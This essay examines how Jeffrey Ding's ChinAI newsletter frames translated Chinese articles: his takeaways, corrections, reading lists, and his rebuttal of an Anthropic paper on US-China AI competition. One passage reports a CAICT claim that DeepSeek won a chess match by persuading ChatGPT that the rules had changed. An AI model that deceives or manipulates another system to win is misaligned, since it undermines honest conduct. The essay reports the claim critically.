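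## Adding commentary and recommended reading

Subscribers who do not read Chinese usually first learn about an article through Ding's notes, so they need to be able to tell the article's points from his opinions.

### Context notes, takeaways and Chinese terms

The context note briefly introduces the article and its source. For the start-up article in issue #328, ChinAI listed the people interviewed: twelve developers, five moderators of AI communities and seven investors. Readers could see that the article was based on the impressions of 24 people, not on a survey.

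The key takeaways come next, usually as a sentence or two in Ding's own words followed by a quotation. *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* (2026) condenses a long Leiphone article on why Chinese companies struggle to copy Palantir, which sends engineers to work inside a client's organization and then builds what they learn into standard products. An industry expert with over 20 years of experience told Leiphone that no Chinese enterprise would sign a $1 billion contract mainly for consulting and on-site work. Menglin Li, a vice-president at the Chinese data company MiningLamp, said its staff had to begin by working out how a client's old systems were built. Ding identifies the speakers, which matters because an executive at a struggling competitor has a reason to blame the customers.

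Ding often puts Chinese names and phrases in brackets, which also helps readers who know no Chinese, because they can paste them into a search engine. The Palantir issue mentions a defense technology company called Stonehenge [中科世通亨奇], and an English search for that name would mostly find the monument. But he doesn't always include the characters. *China's Compute Year in Review* (2026) referred to a chipmaker as Muxi without them, and two weeks later an article title in Around the Horn used the company's English name, MetaX. A newcomer could easily have taken them for two companies. The takeaway that mentioned Muxi also introduced the "Four Little Dragons" of Chinese chip design but named only three.

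Some of Ding's notes correct or qualify the Chinese source. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* claimed that DeepSeek had beaten ChatGPT at Chinese chess by persuading it that the rules had changed. Ding thought CAICT had named the wrong game, and added a footnote about a chess YouTuber's video of the match. CAICT also warned that people could install KawaiiGPT, a black-market hacking tool, in under five minutes. Ding quoted an English-language analysis that found such tools "technically underwhelming".

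Ding often marks his own opinions with "I think", but not always. One takeaway in the Palantir issue begins with the statement that AI "doesn't just magically solve diffusion challenges" caused by China's lower rates of digitization. This is close to the conclusion of Ding's own research, and readers cannot tell from the email whether the argument came from Leiphone or from him.

Later in that issue he does write "I think", when he argues that people wrongly assume Chinese technology companies and the military work together seamlessly. As evidence, he cites Menglin Li's remark that Palantir lets its employees serve as commissioned officers, which would be "almost unimaginable in China". That is a real difference if Li is right, but a company can work closely with an army without its staff becoming officers.

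### Two sets of opinions in issue #73

When someone else supplies the analysis, readers also need to know which opinions are Ding's. In ChinAI issue #73, an anonymous contributor's takeaways from the Beijing Academy of AI conference come first, followed by Ding's under the label "Jeff's thoughts".

Ding only partly shared the contributor's doubts about Peng Cheng Laboratory, which extended to CloudBrain, its shared computing system. He thought CloudBrain was useful because it gave universities and smaller companies access to computing power, but he was less impressed by its planned growth from 100 to 1,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). CloudBrain linked machines in Guangzhou, Hefei and Shenzhen, and computers in different cities exchange data slowly, so their combined speed is higher than they can reach on a single task.

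Ding was harsher about the academy itself. Its dean had said that the academy's research institute released Objects365, the world's largest dataset of labeled images for training software to detect objects. Ding found that the paper introducing the dataset came from Megvii and was supervised by the company's chief scientist. The paper listed support from a national research program, a Beijing science program and the academy. Ding recognized the two programs as established funders but could not see what the academy had added. He wrote that it might have been money or coordination, but his "cynical take" was that the academy's contribution was mostly public relations.

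The authorship is good evidence that Megvii led the work and that the dean was claiming a lot of credit. The acknowledgements are much weaker evidence for the cynical take, because they show that the academy gave some support but not how much or what kind. Labelling the images in such a dataset by hand is expensive, so a grant could have made a large difference.

Megvii was also closer to the academy than Ding suggested. The contributor's context note lists Megvii among the organizations that supported the academy's creation, and the two had already set up a joint laboratory. The dataset may have come out of that partnership, in which case the dean had some basis for his claim. Ding did not report asking either organization. But he made clear that he was guessing, and he criticized only the academy's technical research, since he thought the academy might be doing good work on ethics and safety.

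### Later notes, corrections and yearly reviews

Ding sometimes adds evidence to an old issue. Issue #61, *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?*, ends with undated "Notes Added Later" about a 2019 study by Genia Kostka. Of the 2,209 people across China who answered Kostka's survey, 80 percent approved of social credit systems, 19 percent were neutral and 1 percent disapproved. These results fit poorly with the issue's title and with the broad public concern described in both of its articles.

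However, the survey does not rule out a backlash against blacklists. More than 80 percent of Kostka's respondents used a commercial social credit system, and only 7 percent reported taking part in one run by a local government. The teacher in #61 was on an official blacklist, which is very different from a commercial score. Some apparent approval may also have been resignation. One person Kostka interviewed saw no point in worrying about data access because the Party could already see everything.

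Ding copied out these findings without saying whether they had changed his mind. Subscribers who read #61 only when it arrived by email would have missed them, although he linked to the issue again in February 2026.

He was more direct about a mistake of his own. In issue #315, *Abandoned?*, Ding checked whether three Chinese organizations were keeping their AI safety tests up to date. He concluded that the scope of CAICT's tests was shrinking, and repeated this in January 2026. Two months later, in *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he wrote that he had been wrong because he had missed CAICT's assessments of 15 coding models from three companies. CAICT had rated two of the models high risk.

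He may have been too hard on himself. Judging by the issue numbers, #315 came out in June 2025, and CAICT released those results in July. His conclusion was probably reasonable at first but out of date by the time he repeated it. The January issue has no note about the correction, so anyone who finds it through a search will see only the old claim.

Ding also returns to old subjects. In May 2018 he wrote about MiningLamp, then known as "China's Palantir", which was trying to sell its software to public security departments. In the 2026 Palantir issue, he reported that Chinese companies were still trying to catch up with Palantir and that the gap was "still very very wide". News reports rarely check such a comparison eight years later. The new evidence comes mainly from one trade outlet's interviews, though. Ding also mentions that Palantir's share price had risen 15-fold since it went public,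 but that reflects investors' views more than the quality of the software.

The yearly reviews, which began in 2019, bring many issues together. In April 2026 Ding marked the eighth year with "Eight things I learned about China's AI ecosystem". The links and images in its podcast entry come partly from earlier issues, including #343, #346 and #347. A new reader can use a review like this to find the translations behind a general claim. But it summarizes articles that Ding chose, so it cannot correct for any bias in his choices.

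### Four to Forward

Ding usually labels his recommendations "must-read" or "should-read", apparently without a strict rule. The must-read in ChinAI issue #258 was a 32-page list of resources on China and AI. One should-read was Kevin Xu's thread on the challenges facing Chinese developers of large AI models, and another was a set of CSET explainers on how developers control what language models write. The last was a Chinese-language report by CCID, a Chinese technology think tank, on China's top 50 computing service providers. The other three recommendations were in English.

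The January 2026 issue on CAICT had a "should-listen" podcast instead of a must-read. Some recommendations, such as an article about museums recreating historical smells, have little to do with China.

Ding sometimes recommends work he does not fully agree with. In #61 he recommended a study by Joy Dantong Ma of MacroPolo, a think tank, on Chinese researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Ma estimated that about three-quarters of them worked outside China. Ding thought this largely made sense but wanted a better explanation of the method. He included Ma's reply that the study used a sample because there were over 15,000 authors in all, too many to trace.

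In #73 Ding praised a set of AI principles from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, and disclosed that he had given the board input in an interview. But in the February 2026 issue on computing power, he recommended two reports from GovAI, the governance center where he had worked at Oxford, without mentioning that connection. Longtime readers probably knew about it, since his biography in older issues included it.

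The reading list is also less regular than the translation. Ding's podcast feed gives the links for ten consecutive issues, published every Monday in early 2026. Eight had a translation document, and at least six had a reading list.

| Issue | Date (2026) | Subject | Translation document | Reading list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #343 | 19 January | CAICT report on AI safety governance | Yes | Yes |
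| #344 | 26 January | Second part of the same report | Yes | Yes |
| #345 | 2 February | Competition to build China's AI "super-app" | Yes | No |
| #346 | 9 February | Ding's article on industry associations | No | Unclear |
| #347 | 16 February | People who resist AI | Yes | Yes |
| #348 | 23 February | China's computing industry in 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| #349 | 2 March | Use of Chinese AI models abroad | Yes | Yes |
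| #350 | 9 March | Around the Horn | No | No |
| #351 | 16 March | CAICT safety evaluations | Yes | Yes |
| #352 | 23 March | Chinese competitors to Palantir | Yes | No |

The feed shows links without the headings above them, so the reading lists for #344, #347 and #349 are inferred from the last few links in each issue. Issues #343 and #344 share a document, so there are seven separate documents in all. Issue #346 ended with a fundraiser for the *Washington Post*'s international employees and a *Wired* story about AI boyfriends, which may have been a short reading list. Ding skipped the list in #352, writing that March Madness, the college basketball tournament, "got the best of me".

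### How far readers can check the commentary

Ding's notes can steer readers even when every quotation is accurate. The computing issue covered "all-in-one machines", which Chinese companies sold as an easy way to install DeepSeek's models. Ding, who studies how AI spreads through the economy, was interested in why the machines had failed to spread it. Some ran only smaller versions of the models, updates could require new hardware, and many buyers just wanted good publicity. Yilun Liu, who wrote the Leiphone article, instead concluded that sellers' advantage lay in their customer relationships and sales channels rather than their technology.

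Ding quoted Liu's conclusion at length, so his readers could see both lessons. If he had left it out, they would have needed the translation document to find it. The document protects readers against selective quotation, at least when it contains the whole article. Readers can also use the link to the Chinese original to put a doubtful passage through translation software and compare the results.

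Neither link helps much when Ding makes a claim that goes beyond the article. For example, nobody could have found his mistake about CAICT's tests by comparing the January translation with the original, because the results he had missed were somewhere else. He had also translated only the first half of that report when he sent the issue, though he told readers so.

Some issues contain no translation. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026) is entirely Ding's own argument and has no reading list. It responds to *2028* (2026), an English-language paper in which the American AI company Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI. Ding disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, four in the main text and three in footnotes, and compares the company's confidence to religious dogma.

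The main disagreement is about speed. Anthropic argued that a government could put a new military AI capability into use within weeks. Ding replied that earlier technologies of this kind spread slowly, and that electricity took decades to transform armed forces. He argued that export controls on chips look less attractive if AI takes at least ten years to have its main effects, because China has time to develop its own chips.

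Ding's history is relevant, but AI may spread faster than electricity did, especially if it helps people build and install better AI. Ding acknowledged this possibility and answered it with an example. Three engineers at OpenAI had built a software product without writing any code by hand, but for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". The example shows that organizations have to adjust, as he says, but also that a small team did so successfully. One reader, who had learned a lot from his book, commented that Ding was still too dismissive of rapid self-improvement in AI.

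Ding also said that people had been telling him since 2017 that human-level AI was two years away. Those forecasts were too early, but later ones could still be right. He ended by saying that many potential critics of the paper now work for Anthropic or hope to, but that does not affect whether the paper is correct.

Readers who don't know Chinese could judge this issue better than most issues, because they could read Anthropic's paper themselves. They also seem to have liked it. In early June 2026 it had 68 likes on Ding's archive page, more than twice as many as any of the other eleven issues listed there. Anthropic's fame probably explains part of that, but a writer who wanted a larger audience might decide to translate less and argue more.
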